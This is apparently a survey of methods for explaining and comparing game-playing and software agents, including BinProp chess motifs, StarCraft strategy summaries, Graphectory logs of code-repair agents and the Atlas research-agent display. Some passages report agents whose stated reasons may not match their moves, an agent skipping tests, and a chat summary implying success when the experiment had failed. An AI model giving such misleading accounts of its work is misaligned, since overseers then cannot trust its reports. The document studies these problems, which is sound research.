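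The researchers based their published figures on 10,000 games of each kind, played with random moves. In Havannah, players place pieces on a board of hexagons and can win by forming a closed loop or by connecting certain parts of the board. Loops ended 73 per cent of the random games and connections ended 27 per cent.

Piette and colleagues note that such figures depend on who is playing. Two agents could therefore each play thousands of games and be described separately. If one won 90 per cent of its Havannah games with a loop and the other 20 per cent, they would clearly play differently. Some concepts would not distinguish the agents. In Amazons, every turn consists of sliding a piece and then shooting an arrow, so sliding and shooting each account for half of all moves whoever plays. Many other concepts describe the board, the rules or the graphics, which are the same for every agent.

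To read an agent's strategy, the researchers propose looking for correlations between the concepts of its moves and the concepts of the states in which it plays them. Suppose two chess agents both capture a piece on 20 per cent of their moves, and each is ahead half the time and behind the other half:

| | Captures when ahead | Captures when behind | Captures overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30% | 10% | 20% |
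| Agent B | 10% | 30% | 20% |

The overall figure does not show how the agents differ. Agent A may be exchanging pieces to protect its lead, while Agent B fights hardest when it is losing.

Piette and colleagues also suggest using concepts to explain why a type of agent does well at some games and badly at others. For example, they say that chess-like games generally favour alpha-beta search over Monte Carlo tree search because of the checkmate rule. They present both ideas as directions for research, and their paper provides a vocabulary without comparing any agents.

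### Concepts that a program finds: BinProp

Ludii's developers had to think of each concept themselves. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) instead uses a language model to propose concepts and a program to test them on real positions. In this method, called BinProp (short for "binary properties"), each concept, or motif, is a short piece of Python code that takes a board and returns true or false for the player whose turn it is.

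The researchers start with 200,000 chess positions and evaluate them with Stockfish, the strongest chess engine. In half of them, the player to move is ahead by the equivalent of 1.25 to 2.5 pawns. In the other half, she is behind by the same amount. BinProp then repeats these steps 100 times:

1. The language model proposes a motif.
2. The program runs the motif on both sets and calculates Δ, the share of winning positions where it is true minus the share of losing positions where it is true.
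3. It rejects the motif if Δ is 0.01 or less.
4. It checks for overlap. If an existing motif is also true in more than 70 per cent of the winning positions where the new one is true, the new motif has to have a higher Δ. It then replaces the old one.
5. The language model sees the results, including examples of positions where a motif failed, and tries again.

The player to move has more material in 61.5 per cent of winning positions and 5.5 per cent of losing ones, so Δ is 0.56. A later proposal, a surplus of pieces other than pawns, held in 10,870 winning positions, but the player also had more material in all of them. The program rejected this proposal because its Δ was only 0.097.

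#### Explaining one move

To explain why an engine prefers a move, BinProp has Stockfish continue the game from that move and from a weaker alternative. It uses four positions that keep the advantage after the preferred move as positives and four positions that follow the alternative as negatives. A motif's fit is the lower of the share of positives where it is true and the share of negatives where it is false. BinProp ranks the motifs by Δ × fit and uses the top three.

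Press and Golubev illustrate one motif with a position from a 2022 game between Carlsen and Erigaisi. The motif requires at least two attacking pieces, more attacks near the enemy king than the opponent has, and an advantage in weak squares. Material is equal in the position. White's bishop on d3 attacks g6 and h7, and White's queen on a3 attacks f8. All three squares are near Black's king, and g6 is weak because Black has left it undefended. Black attacks nothing near White's king. White has two attackers, three attacks against none, and one weak square against none, so the motif is true.

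Suppose this position is one of the positives for a move by White, and the alternative would have given Black time to defend. The choice of motif might then look like this, with invented figures except for the first Δ:

| Motif | Δ | True on positives | False on negatives | Fit | Δ × fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More material | 0.56 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pressure on the king | 0.08 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
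| Two bishops against one | 0.04 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

Extra material is the most common sign of a winning position, but White has none here. White has the two bishops after either move, so they can't explain the choice. BinProp would therefore explain the move by the pressure on the king. A script turns the facts into sentences such as "White's bishop on d3 attacks g6 and h7", a language model makes them more readable, and another script checks the result against the board.

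#### Testing the motifs on new positions

A motif can fit eight boards by chance. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated one set of positives from the negatives but did little to explain why White was better. Press and Golubev test each motif on 24 new boards: eight positives, eight negatives and eight "nearby negatives". In a nearby negative, the player makes the preferred move but later loses the advantage with a weaker one. The motif's score is its lowest accuracy on the three groups. A motif that correctly classifies seven positives, six negatives and two nearby negatives scores 2/8, or 0.25.

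The researchers compared BinProp with simply asking the same language model for motifs. They used eight models and 100 starting positions per game:

| Game | Scores when asked directly | Scores with BinProp | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.031–0.173 | 0.174–0.296 | 8 of 8 |
| Go | 0.051–0.245 | 0.149–0.314 | 8 of 8 |
| Draughts | 0.130–0.425 | 0.241–0.528 | 7 of 8 |
| Shogi | 0.086–0.300 | 0.233–0.336 | 8 of 8 |

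Anthropic's Fable 5 had the highest BinProp score in chess and Go, but in draughts its score fell from 0.355 to 0.241.

The best chess motifs are much better than those language models write when asked directly, but scores are still low. A motif that was true or false at random on each board would average about 0.35, more than any model achieved in chess, Go or shogi. Real motifs can score worse than random because they tend to give the same result on similar boards. A motif that is true on all eight positives may also be true on all eight nearby negatives, and then it scores 0. Even the best chess motifs often stay true after an advantage has gone.

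It is also unclear which steps matter. In shorter runs with the four best chess models, three scored higher when they proposed motifs independently, without feedback. In a separate test with four models, choosing at random among motifs that fitted the eight boards worked about as well as ranking them by Δ × fit. Skipping the check for fit was much worse, reducing one model's score from 0.178 to 0.016.

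#### What chess masters preferred

Fifteen titled players read pairs of explanations, one from BinProp and one from asking the same model directly, and chose the one that better explained why a position favoured White or Black. They chose BinProp's explanation in 59.9 per cent of 232 comparisons, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.5 to 70.9. That interval includes an even split, so the study doesn't establish that titled players prefer BinProp.

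Two masters judging the same question agreed only 63 per cent of the time. On questions where everyone agreed, the share for BinProp rose to 74.6 per cent, but the interval was even wider, from 48.4 to 94.7. Selecting unanimous questions also tends to make any majority look larger. The study didn't ask the masters to predict a move or choose between engines, so it doesn't show whether the explanations would help with either.

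#### From explaining moves to comparing players

BinProp explains why one move is better than another, but Press and Golubev did not use it to compare how agents play overall. The closest they come is comparing nine mistakes by top chess players with the moves Stockfish chose. Each mistake is a disagreement state between a person and an engine, but nine separate decisions by different players don't describe any one player's strategy.

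Someone could compare agents by starting them all from the same thousand positions and counting how often each motif is true ten moves later. This would miss habits that don't affect the result, such as Centre's opening, because BinProp keeps only motifs that are more common in winning positions.

Some motifs are also too broad for comparing agents. Fable 5 combined several ideas in 19 of its 20 motifs. One of them can be true because the player can win a piece, is attacking a weak pawn, has an advanced passed pawn or is attacking the king. Two agents might satisfy it equally often for different reasons. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored almost as high in chess with simpler motifs. Of its 30 motifs, 20 are about a single idea each, and these would be easier to use in a comparison.

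### Three agents in the same battles

*A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022) describes three StarCraft II agents in the same terms. An "expert" agent followed rules the researchers had written, another had learned through reinforcement learning, and the third acted at random. All three were given the same 1,000 starting situations. The main goal was to destroy the enemy's command centre. An agent could first capture other buildings, including a starport, which gave it aircraft that the enemy could not shoot down.

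A program described every step with 51 features. Some were conditions, such as whether the enemy was defending the command centre, and others were actions, such as whether ground units were advancing on the starport. These summary figures already show some differences:

| | Expert | Trained agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed the command centre | 52% | 13% | 4% |
| Destroyed the starport, when there was one | 31% | 25% | 6% |
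| Lost all its units | 19% | 24% | 63% |
| Time with the enemy under attack | 37% | 18% | 15% |

The trained agent destroyed the starport nearly as often as the expert did, but it destroyed the command centre only a quarter as often. It had apparently learned the first part of the task better than the second.

#### Finding an agent's strategies

An average can't show whether an agent always does the same thing or switches between strategies. The framework therefore sorts each agent's battles into groups by which conditions occurred and which actions followed which. It found four groups for the expert and four for the trained agent.

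It then describes each group with two kinds of statement: "when this condition holds, the agent takes this action for a while" and "the agent takes this action until it reaches this goal". The program tries many combinations of features and favours those that distinguish the agent from the random one. If a statement is true in a share p of the agent's battles and a share q of the random agent's, and p is at least as large as q, its score is

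D = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

In every battle in one of the expert's groups, its units came close to the command centre and it had aircraft. The random agent came close in 50 per cent of its battles but had aircraft in only 5 per cent. Because p is 1 for both features, the score is ln(1 / q), which gives about 0.7 for coming close and 3.0 for having aircraft. Having aircraft is more informative about the expert's strategy because an agent seldom gets them by chance.

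In this group, the expert captured the starport and then attacked the command centre with aircraft while its ground units stayed still. A similar group for the trained agent contained 158 of the 900 battles that the researchers sorted, but in these the agent ordered its aircraft to attack whatever they met on the way and often pulled its ground units back. In its largest group, with 535 battles, the agent usually tried to capture one building and then wandered around the middle of the map, apparently avoiding the enemy.

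The researchers also drew a map for each group, using colour to show where units were early and late in the battle. The expert's units followed narrow, consistent paths, the trained agent's spread over a wider area, and the random agent's covered the map most evenly.

#### How well the descriptions matched

The expert's rules provided a ground truth, and the descriptions matched them well. For example, under these rules the expert attacks directly when the path is clear and nobody is defending the command centre, and the framework found this tactic. This was an easier test than describing a new agent, because the researchers had chosen the features partly based on the expert's rules.

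The descriptions of the trained agent are harder to check. The framework found no tactic that explained its wandering, so Sequeira and colleagues conclude that the agent was indecisive rather than acting on purpose. But the agent may have had a purpose that the two kinds of statement couldn't express.

The framework also sorts each agent's battles separately, so readers have to work out which groups match across agents. Sorting all the agents' battles together would show how often each agent used the same strategy. The researchers did not test the descriptions or maps on people.

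### Language models as players

Language models can describe their own strategies by giving a reason for each move. *Game Reasoning Arena* (2025) compares models by the kinds of reasons they state in board games, and finds that larger models give a wider variety. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) collected reasons for nearly 32,000 moves in repeated games. Two other language models classified a sample of 3,195 reasons and agreed 84 per cent of the time on whether the player was thinking about how long the game would last. This shows that the two models interpreted the reasons similarly, but a player can give a clear reason that did not influence its move.

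#### Checking reasons against moves

*Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) checked whether a model's stated reasons matched its moves. GPT-4.1-mini chose and explained a move in each of 200 chess endgame puzzles. Parfenova removed every direct mention of the move and asked language models to identify it from the board and the remaining text. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 38 to 40 per cent of its own moves, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B recovered only 6 to 10 per cent.

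A further test with 50 of the puzzles shows where the information came from:

| What the guessing model saw | Llama was right | Qwen was right |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Board and explanation without the move | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and an explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Board and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The explanations helped a lot only when they named the move. Part of the gap arose because the guessing models often failed to give a readable answer. Llama gave one in 44 per cent of cases when the explanation left out the move and in 88 per cent when the explanation named it. But the gap remained among Llama's readable answers, of which about 17 per cent were right without the move and 77 per cent with it.

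Using the right chess terms was not a sign of good play either. In pawn endings, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 55 per cent of its moves when the explanation mentioned a concept typical of such endings, and 26 per cent when it didn't, but the moves were correct 14 and 11 per cent of the time, respectively. Parfenova's study tests explanations and does not compare players' strategies, but it casts doubt on comparisons based only on stated reasons, which could differ between two models that make the same moves.

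#### Fitting programs to moves

The other option is to ignore the reasons and look for a simple program that predicts each player's moves. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) did this for rock-paper-scissors in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. They used data from 411 people who had played 300-round games against 15 simple bots, and had four language models from 2025 play the same bots. Each bot had a pattern that an attentive player could exploit.

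For each kind of player, a system called AlphaEvolve used a language model to write and revise programs that predict the next move. Wang and colleagues then took the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one. All the programs estimated how well different moves paid off and tried to predict the opponent, but they kept different records of the opponent's moves:

| Player | What the program records about the opponent | Numbers stored |
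|---|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | How often it plays each move | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | How often each move follows each previous move | 9 |
| GPT 5.1 | A record with one more dimension | 27 |

Suppose a bot repeatedly plays rock, paper, scissors in that order. A record of how often it plays each move shows only that it plays each one a third of the time, while a record of which move follows which shows that paper always follows rock. Both Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' more detailed records.

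The researchers also adjusted each program's parameters to the other players' data and tested how well it predicted them. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 were almost interchangeable, so these three seem to play in similar ways. The program for people predicted the language models significantly worse than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs were likewise significantly worse than the program for people at predicting human players.

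This compares the players without relying on what they say about themselves. But Wang and colleagues did not check the programs against the models' stated reasons or inner workings, and they describe the programs as hypotheses. The size of the opponent record can't explain every difference between the players, because it is the same for people and GPT OSS 120B, yet people got better during a game while GPT OSS 120B got worse. A single program for 411 people may also describe few of them well if some count moves and others look for sequences.

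Fitted programs may be too complicated to read in larger games. In *Towards Cognitive-Plausible Explanations for Board Game Agents with Genetic Programming*, Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues predicted an agent's moves with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. Small programs supplied the questions, such as whether a certain corner was empty. The tree needed 21 programs for tic-tac-toe and 379 for Connect 4, where the researchers found it incomprehensible. Many of the programs checked only one or two squares, so they suggest adding higher-level concepts such as counting pieces. They explain one agent at a time and leave comparing human and computer players to future work.

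## Interactive displays of many recorded runs

A shared vocabulary lets people compare agents without watching them in pairs, but somebody has to find the right concepts first. A person who doesn't yet know what to look for has to start from recordings, and the number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of recordings. If a run is one recorded trajectory, n runs make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, since each run pairs with n − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. At two minutes per comparison:

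| Runs | Pairs | Time to compare every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 30 minutes |
| 20 | 190 | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| 100 | 4,950 | 165 hours |

Someone who only wants to rank the runs can skip many pairs, because if she prefers A to B and B to C, she needn't compare A with C. But each answer can at best halve the number of orders still possible, so ranking 100 runs can take about 525 comparisons (log₂ 100!), or more than 17 hours. Skipping pairs also doesn't help her understand the differences, because knowing how A differs from B and B from C may not show her how A differs from C. Even with fifteen pairs, participants in the board-game study had to choose which ones to watch.

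### Comparing groups of runs

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets people compare whole groups of runs at once. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose which of two short recordings they prefer. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these preferences, and the agent then trains to get a high score from it. Teaching a simulated robot to walk this way can take over 700 comparisons, and the user normally cannot choose which pairs she sees.

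The recordings all come from one robot as it learns, so the interface doesn't compare different agents. But its user, like someone with many runs from several agents, has to find the important differences without watching every pair of runs.

The program first measures how different the recordings are using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of one recording to line it up with another, so similar jumps still match if one starts later. It then merges the most similar recordings into groups, and those groups into larger ones, until only one group is left.

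A ring chart shows the result. Each segment of the innermost ring is one recording, and the segments further out are larger and larger groups. The user can click an outer segment to select a whole group, or an innermost one to add or remove a single recording. Kompatscher and colleagues also tried two kinds of scatterplot, in which the user would have to draw around the groups herself. In ten test cases, recordings in the same group had more similar rewards with the ring chart's method than with either scatterplot. Similar rewards within a group matter because the user judges each group as a whole.

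The two selected groups then appear side by side as videos. The user can remove a recording or move it to the other group before she says which group is closer to what she wants. The program turns her answer into preferences between individual recordings. Groups of eight and five would make 40 pairs, but the program samples only eight of them, enough for every recording to appear at least once. When the researchers used all the pairs, the robot often got stuck with mediocre behaviour. Even with sampling, one good recording in the worse group can produce preferences that the user would reject if she saw the pairs.

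#### Suggesting the next comparison

Coloured lines across the middle of the ring show which recordings the user has already compared, and grey lines suggest new comparisons. The suggestions come from three small reward models that started with different random weights. If their predictions differ widely, the user's answer is likely to be informative. The program scores two groups as follows, leaving out a tiny term that prevents division by zero:

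score = v_between / (r × v_within)

Here v_between is how much the models' predictions vary, on average, for pairs of recordings from different groups, v_within is the same average for pairs from the same group, and r is the size of the larger group divided by the size of the smaller. If v_between is 0.9 and v_within is 0.2, groups of six and four would score 0.9 / (1.5 × 0.2) = 3, while two groups of five would score 4.5.

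The three models can also agree and be wrong, so the user may do better by choosing some comparisons herself. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot that mostly falls over at first. If the user only teaches it that standing is better than lying down, it will learn to stand still. She also needs to show it that crawling forward is better than lying still.

The researchers first tested the interface with simulated users on six tasks. They report that simulated users who chose their own groups achieved a 69.34 per cent higher return than those who compared pairs. This figure seems to be a difference in rescaled scores rather than a percentage increase, because it equals the sum of two smaller advantages they report, 41.3 and 28.04. The simulated users who chose groups did so using each group's true average reward, which a real person can't see.

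Other simulated users compared only the groups the program suggested. With the same number of preferences, these users did worse than those who compared pairs. Grouping therefore seems to help mainly by producing more preferences, unless the user also chooses informative groups.

#### Ten people and a hopping robot

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning then taught a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right. Each used both the group interface and ordinary pairwise comparison, in an order that varied between participants, and had 21 minutes to give feedback with each. With the group interface, the researchers asked them to follow the program's suggestions about two-thirds of the time.

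The robots trained with the group interface earned a mean reward of 1043, compared with 648 for pairwise comparison. The group interface produced the better robot in seven of the ten sessions. Kompatscher and colleagues say they cannot claim statistical significance with so few people. If the interfaces were equally good, the group interface would still win at least seven of ten sessions about 17 per cent of the time. The best robot trained with the group interface earned over 2,500, so the other nine averaged less than 900, still above 648.

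The group interface also yielded 86.7 per cent more preferences in the same time. This figure includes preferences that the program generated from each group answer, so it doesn't mean that people made more judgements. Participants generally found the group interface more efficient but harder to use. Even the person who trained the best robot called it more mentally demanding.

Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 recordings at a time. Six agents with 20 runs each would fit within that limit, even though those 120 runs make 7,140 pairs. If a designer coloured the recordings by agent, a group in a single colour would suggest a habit that only that agent had. The researchers did not test this use.

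### From a software agent's log to a graph

A robot's movements fit into a short video, but a language model that repairs software leaves a text log that can run to thousands of lines. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced Graphectory, a method that turns each log into a graph. They used it to study eight agents, built by combining each of two frameworks, SWE-agent and OpenHands, with four language models. The frameworks let a model read files, edit code and run tests.

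Every agent tried to fix the same 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real reports from the code-sharing site GitHub. The resulting 4,000 runs make almost eight million pairs. Graphectory processes each log as follows:

1. It splits chains of commands into single actions.
2. It makes one node for each distinct action, such as viewing a certain file. If the agent repeats the action, the path returns to the same node, so repetition appears as a loop.
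3. It draws one kind of arrow to show the order of the actions and another to show how folders, files and blocks of code contain one another.
4. It assigns each action to a phase: localization (L) for finding the bug, patching (P) for changing the code, or validation (V) for checking the change. Other actions, such as submitting the result, count as general.
5. It writes the phases as a string of letters, with a number for consecutive actions in the same phase.

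The phase depends on both the command and its context. Running a test before any edit counts as localization, because it helps find the bug, while running it afterwards counts as validation. Two of the researchers and GPT-5 labelled the commands independently, and the researchers then settled any differences.

Two runs on the same bug show why this is useful. SWE-agent fixed it once with the model Devstral Small and once with DeepSeek-V3. The two patches were almost identical, but the strings were L₅P₅LPV for Devstral and L₆P for DeepSeek. Devstral took five actions to find the bug and five to edit the code, two of them repeats of a failed edit. It then looked at the file again, made another edit and ran a test. DeepSeek found the bug, edited the code once and submitted the patch without running a test. The benchmark counts both runs as successes, but someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised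 might care a great deal about the missing test.

The labels can mislead. If an agent rereads ordinary code after editing it, Graphectory calls this localization, even if the agent is checking its own patch. An L late in the string therefore doesn't necessarily mean the agent lost track of the bug.

#### Looking through thousands of runs

*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) makes the method available in a web browser. It translates each framework's commands into a common format before building the graph, so runs from SWE-agent and OpenHands have the same kinds of nodes and phases. The average log has 35,664 lines, but its graph has only about 35 nodes. Clicking a node shows the agent's stated reasoning, its command and the output. The main canvas shows only the selected run's graph, so to compare two runs the user has to switch between them or open a second window.

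For larger comparisons, the viewer draws a flow diagram. Each column is a position in the sequence of phases, and each bar's height shows how many runs were in that phase. The bands between columns show how many runs moved from one phase to the next. The user can limit the diagram to successful or failed runs, hide the thinnest bands and choose how many transitions to show.

Liu and colleagues saw in their flow diagrams that SWE-agent usually left localization (L) after one or two transitions and then alternated between patching (P) and validation (V). OpenHands spent longer on localization with the same models. The diagrams summarise hundreds of runs, so nobody has to compare runs in pairs, but they don't show the path each run took. A diagram would look the same whether half the runs went L, P, V and the other half V, P, L, or half went L, P, L and the other half V, P, V.

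#### How the eight agents differed

The number of distinct actions per run, from Jyu and colleagues, varied almost sixfold. The table also gives the main phase pattern that Liu and colleagues found in successful runs on easy bugs, which take a person less than 15 minutes to fix:

| Model | Actions with SWE-agent | Actions with OpenHands | Pattern with SWE-agent | Pattern with OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
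| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.6 | 19.5 | LPV | LPV |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.0 | 26.0 | LPV | LPV |
| Devstral Small | 23.5 | 72.5 | L₂PV | L₈PVLV |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.5 | 59.9 | LPVLVL | L₄PVLVL |

Every model took more distinct actions with OpenHands, probably because OpenHands gives more detailed instructions. But the increase was less than a third for Claude and more than threefold for Devstral. Liu and colleagues think Devstral's increase was larger because its developers trained it with OpenHands. A user who saw Devstral in only one framework could therefore mistake an effect of combining the model with that framework for a habit of the model.

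The patterns describe the runs only roughly, because a pattern counted as shared if it occurred in just 30 per cent of the runs in its category. Most runs may have followed other patterns. Four of the eight agents have the pattern LPV, including DeepSeek-V3 with SWE-agent, even though it skipped validation in the earlier example.

Failed runs generally had larger graphs and more loops than successful ones. In an extreme case, SWE-agent with Devstral tried to edit one file 183 times before reaching its spending limit. For Claude, however, graph size did not reliably distinguish failures from successes. Claude succeeded more often than the weaker models but also showed more signs of inefficiency, such as viewing the same file repeatedly. A large graph can therefore reflect either trouble or thoroughness, depending on the agent, so users can't rank agents by graph size.

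Chance also affects comparisons between single runs. Liu and colleagues took 153 problems on which SWE-agent had gone wrong, for example by looping or skipping a phase, and repeated each run three times. The fault recurred in at least two of the three repeats for only 86 problems. On another run, Devstral might therefore skip the test and DeepSeek might run one. Averages over 500 bugs are much more reliable than a comparison of two graphs.

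The researchers also tested whether correcting these faults would help by adding a monitor that warned the agent when it looped, stalled or skipped a phase. On the 86 problems, the percentages they report correspond to about 9 successful repairs without the monitor and 19 with it. The true improvement may be smaller, because they used a stricter standard without the monitor, counting a repair only if the agent succeeded in every repeated run they kept.

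### A tree of one long run

Graphectory records what an agent did, but a comparison may also depend on what it decided not to do. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a display for an AI agent that searches scientific papers, proposes hypotheses and runs experiments for an hour or more. The display shows one run as a tree with the research goal at the root. Each node is one turn by the agent, and the branches show which options it pursued, deferred or ruled out, with a reason for each one ruled out. Runs in the user study averaged 16 turns, 22 deferred options and 6 ruled-out options.

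Atlas could help someone compare two runs if she could match their decisions. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent studies why language models fail at long tasks even when they can look up documents. It rules out research on questions that require combining several facts, because it considers the topic too poorly defined. If another agent pursued that topic, their disagreement would be worth examining. But the second agent might word the topic differently or reach it ten turns later, so a program would have to recognise that both had faced the same choice.

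Both agents would also need the same goal, tools, time limit and instructions for recording alternatives, and each would need several runs to show which choices were consistent. In some phases, Atlas instructs its agent to list two or three deferred options unless only one direction is plausible, so the number of side branches partly reflects the instructions. The agent also writes the reasons itself, and Parfenova's chess study showed that a language model's stated reasons may reveal little about its choices.

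Suh and colleagues mention another 2026 system, AgentTrails, that helps users compare runs by graphing which tool calls and outputs depend on one another. Atlas also shows the rejected options, but for only one run at a time.

### What users had to judge

Jyu and colleagues tested their Graphectory Viewer with five people. Each person had ten minutes to complete five tasks with SWE-agent's text-based viewer, then ten minutes to complete the same tasks with Graphectory Viewer on a different set of 25 runs. The tasks included finding a run in which the agent repeated a command at least 20 times and finding one with an output longer than 20,000 characters. Together, the five people gave 2 correct answers out of 25 with the text viewer and 21 with Graphectory Viewer.

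This is a large improvement, but everyone used Graphectory Viewer second, after already practising the tasks. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge this and that the tasks may favour a visual display. All the runs came from SWE-agent with Devstral, so nobody had to judge how two agents differed. A short search program could have answered several of the questions.

Suh and colleagues asked 14 researchers to review one run with Atlas and another with an ordinary chat window and file viewer. The two runs concerned different research questions, so participants were comparing only the displays. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Suh and colleagues did not check whether participants had understood the decisions correctly, and they acknowledge that the ratings don't establish better accuracy. During a week of free use,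 however, one participant used the tree to correct a mistake. The chat summary had suggested that an experiment succeeded, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to obtain the intended data.

The robot study came closest to measuring whether people judge differences correctly, because Kompatscher and colleagues could check people's preferences against the task's true reward. The error rate was 10.8 per cent when people compared groups of recordings and 12.8 per cent when they compared pairs. Kompatscher and colleagues report no significance test for this gap, and people who could choose their own groups may have chosen easier comparisons. People also judged which recordings of one robot were better, not how two agents differed.

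The Graphectory runs would allow a more direct test. An experimenter could show people either the flow diagrams or the logs of two agents and ask which agent more often submits a patch without testing it. To mark the answers, she would have to count the untested patches by hand in the original logs. If she used Graphectory's labels instead, any mistake in them would affect both the diagrams and the answer key.
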